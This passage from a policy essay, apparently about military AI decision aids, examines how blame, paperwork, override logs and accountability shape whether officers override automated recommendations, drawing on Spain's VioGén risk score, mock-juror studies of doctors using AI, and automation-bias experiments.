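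None of these works follows officers' careers after they overrode a tool, so they cannot establish the ratio of *O* to *A* in any armed force. A study of those careers would need to compare officers who overrode with officers who accepted, and in each group those who were right with those who were wrong. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in the promotion rate from 70% to 60%, it would need about 350 officers in each group. Officers who override may also be bolder or more experienced than those who don't, which could affect their promotion regardless of the override. Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, also found "surprisingly little research" on accountability when people work with automation.

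### Forms, clicks and logs

An armed force can change how much effort each override takes without changing its promotion system. Talbert gives the example of a screen on which approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five. Four extra clicks matter little for one target, but an officer with hundreds to review will notice them. He may also conclude that his superiors expect him to approve.

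Requiring officers to give a written reason makes overriding a tool more work. Wong and Gerras report that in Iraq and Afghanistan, every contact with the enemy required a "storyboard", a slide with pictures and a description of the event. According to one senior officer, people stopped reporting some contacts to avoid the work. A captain said that after a couple of months he was copying text from old storyboards into new ones. If overrides needed a similar report, officers would probably make fewer of them, and the reasons they gave might soon all look alike.

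Officers can also override a tool secretly by changing what goes into it. One captain admitted falsifying how far a lieutenant had stood from a bomb blast. The true distance could have led to the lieutenant's evacuation for possible brain injury, and the captain wanted to keep him as platoon leader during a handover. In effect the captain overruled a medical procedure while the paperwork showed that he had followed it. The procedure's designers could not learn from his objection, and a doctor who later relied on the form would have had the wrong distance. Analysts can hide a disagreement in the same way by choosing a radius that brings a casualty estimate below a limit.

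If officers must also justify acceptances, the effort this takes, *a*, partly offsets the burden of overriding. The threshold becomes (*O* + *c* − *a*) / (*A* + *O*), so equal paperwork for both choices restores the original ratio, but it also doubles the opportunities for stock phrases. Wong and Gerras recommend that the Army check minor matters by sampling or auditing instead of asking officers to sign for everything, and this could also work here. If 2% of acceptances contain a mistake that a careful reviewer would spot, a full review of 50 random acceptances would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. Officers would not know in advance which acceptances they would have to defend.

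A log of overrides can protect an officer by proving that he raised a doubt before a disaster. But if superiors can see the log, they can also use it to compare officers by how often they disagree with the tool. Suppose 40 equally careful officers each handle 200 recommendations a month and override an average of four. By chance alone, about two of them will record eight or more overrides in a given month. A colonel who looks only at the totals might think those two are obstructive, or that the other officers aren't paying attention.

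Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a case in which such a log could save lives. A drone is flying over a unit that has begun killing civilians, as American soldiers did at My Lai in 1968, and it warns the commander that the people below are unarmed. He can ignore the warning, but less freely if the drone also reports his decision to higher headquarters.

Here the machine recommends restraint, so the log discourages the commander from overriding it. A targeting tool usually recommends a strike, so a similar log would discourage him from sparing someone. An armed force could avoid this by reporting upwards only those overrides that put civilians in more danger. Police in Spain have for years used a risk score that treats overrides differently depending on their direction.

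### Spanish police and the VioGén score

VioGén is a Spanish government system that estimates how likely a woman who has reported her partner or former partner is to suffer further violence. It is only an analogy for military work, since the police officer usually meets the woman and the score determines how much protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes a version in which an officer recorded whether each of 35 warning signs was present. The software added up their weights and gave one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which the officer could raise but not lower.

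Police officers left the algorithm's risk level unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas, which audits algorithms, traces this figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave about the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Either practice hardly changed or the officials were repeating the old figure.

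Killings are rare compared with the number of assessments, so the blame model may not predict more overrides, as it first seems to. It seems to predict them because raising a score unnecessarily wastes some police time, whereas the consequences are terrible and public if an officer leaves the score low and the man kills the woman. According to The Star, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women since 2007 after VioGén had assessed them. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that introduced the system's current rules, puts the number of women in the system at more than 831,500. That is about one killing for every 3,400 women.

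At that average risk, if officers were blamed only after a killing, the blame would have to be 3,400 times as bad as the trouble of raising a score before raising it became the safer choice for them. The risk would be much higher than average where an officer had a specific reason to worry about a woman. Still, the calculation shows how accepting a score can be the easy choice even if superiors would punish a mistake severely. Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the score when the pandemic increased their workload, as one would expect if extra work discourages overrides.

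Eticas concludes from the 95% acceptance rate that officers are handing their judgement over to the system. The rate alone is not enough to support this, because officers should accept a good score often. In a judicial review of 98 killings, the system had rated 55 of the victims as being at negligible or low risk, but about 87% of active cases in 2021 were at those two levels. If the other 43 victims had higher scores, women at the two lowest levels were about one-fifth as likely to be killed as the rest, so the score did contain information about risk, although it was badly wrong for 55 women.

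Other figures suggest that officers could have raised more scores. The interior ministry reported that about 8% of women rated as negligible risk and 14% of those rated low had reported further harm. At those rates, these women would make up between 9% and 10% of all 2021 cases, whereas officers changed only 5% of scores. Even if every change had been for a woman who would be harmed again, officers would have missed about half of such women. But about eight times as many women at the same two levels reported no further harm, and officers could not know for certain who would be harmed again.

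The designers set the score's cut-offs so that few dangerous cases would get a low rating, but also so that the number of cases at each level would match the protection that a short-staffed police force could provide. An officer who raised a score was therefore asking for more protection than the designers had allowed for, and he may have known that his own station would have to provide it.

Spain's government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness, and the new rules took effect that June, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). *Estadísticas del Sistema VioGén* (2026) lists four levels, starting at "low", down from five. The 95% figure therefore describes the older scale, and officers may now change scores more or less often.

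### Doctors in front of mock jurors

Studies of medical liability come closer to measuring *O* and *A*, because participants judge a professional who has followed or rejected a machine's advice. In "When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?" (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the decision harmed the patient.

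When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice brought the doctor no similar leniency. Overriding the AI was therefore riskiest for the doctor when its advice matched standard practice. Military planning tools may often give such advice, because their developers tend to train or check them against doctrine. An officer who rejects such a tool's plan may have to justify departing from both the tool's advice and doctrine.

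In NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a disease on a scan. In one version, the AI had also missed it. In another, the AI had found the disease but the radiologist had disagreed.

| Disease | Sided with the patient if the AI also missed it | Sided with the patient if the AI found it | Implied threshold for overriding |
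|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% | 0.59 |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% | 0.55 |

The last column uses the share of jurors who sided with the patient as a rough measure of blame in the model. Jurors blamed the radiologist who rejected correct advice more than the one who shared the machine's mistake, but not five times as much. A doctor who feared only these jurors would still override most advice she thought was wrong.

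Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. This suggests that putting a tool's false-alarm rate next to its recommendation in the file would be a simple way to protect officers.

Mock jurors are civilians judging a stranger from a short story, whereas an officer's superiors know him, share his profession and may have approved the tool themselves. But researchers could easily use the same method with the military by asking colonels to rate fictional captains whose files differ only in whether they overrode the tool and whether they turned out to be right. The differences in the ratings would give direct estimates of *O*, *A* and the fixed penalty for overriding.

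### Being answerable for the right thing

People follow bad advice even when they have nothing to lose, so fear of blame cannot explain every failure to override. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid. The aid gave correct advice 94% of the time. The students who used it knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges never were, but they followed it in an average of 3.92 of the six cases where the two conflicted.

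The students estimated the aid's accuracy at only 82%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they did this. They gave 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the students without the aid, so taking it away would have been a poor remedy. The blame model applies only to an officer who has noticed a conflict and formed a doubt, and some of these students may not have done both.

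In "Accountability and Automation Bias" (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But an officer who has to process a certain number of targets a day is accountable for speed, which gives him a reason to check less. Talbert similarly warns that better screens will not protect people's judgement if the organisation punishes them for exercising that judgement.

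The result was less clear with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did make fewer errors. One explanation is that professional pilots already feel responsible for their passengers, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. But the researchers found the link with felt accountability only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

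Requiring one more signature probably would not improve a staff officer's decisions. Wong and Gerras describe officers who sign so many statements that a signature no longer feels like a promise. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision aids can weaken a user's sense of responsibility. Checking a random sample of an officer's decisions and discussing them with him might improve accuracy more than adding a signature box to every screen.

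### Whether responsibility belongs with the designers

Some writers think it is a mistake to focus so much on the last person in the chain. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in another essay for the Modern War Institute that last-minute overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest. He imagines soldiers looking for a white van that intelligence has linked to a threat. If the van's route and behaviour are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build the same clues into a model. A tired soldier with seconds to decide will probably do no better than the model when the situation is too new for it.

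Santoro thinks leaders should decide beforehand how many missed threats they will accept to avoid attacking an innocent driver. Engineers, procurement officers and commanders would share responsibility for the result. Military law already distinguishes an honest mistake from negligence and intent, and he would extend that distinction to the people who build and buy the system.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes a case where overriding the computer would plainly be harmful. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps his hands off the stick because the computer sets the angle more safely than he could. He is still responsible for the aircraft. Kahn expects armed forces to write rules on who is responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already have for ships that run aground.

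These arguments are convincing for decisions that take seconds, and the Patriot shootdowns support them. They are weaker for planning staffs. A catapult launch follows known physics, and everyone can see at once whether it worked. A database may not show whether a building is still a barracks, but an officer with an hour to spare can try to find out. Santoro's case is strongest when the operator has no more information than the system, but a staff often has more.

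Moving responsibility to the designers could also make officers more passive. If superiors stop blaming officers for mistaken acceptances, *A* falls towards zero and the threshold for overriding rises towards 1. Santoro does not propose to excuse operators and wants them to watch for signs that the whole system is failing. But an officer who reports such a failure may stop everyone's work instead of rejecting one target, so the report could harm his career more than an ordinary override would.

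His proposal to set the balance of errors in advance could still help an officer who has doubts. If leaders decide that a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, they can tell officers to refuse whenever their doubt exceeds 5%, and then judge them by whether the doubt was reasonable. An officer who refuses at 10% doubt has followed this policy, even though the target will prove genuine in nine out of ten such cases. The officer's superiors would have to accept those missed targets, which they are unlikely to do if they are rated on the number of targets struck.
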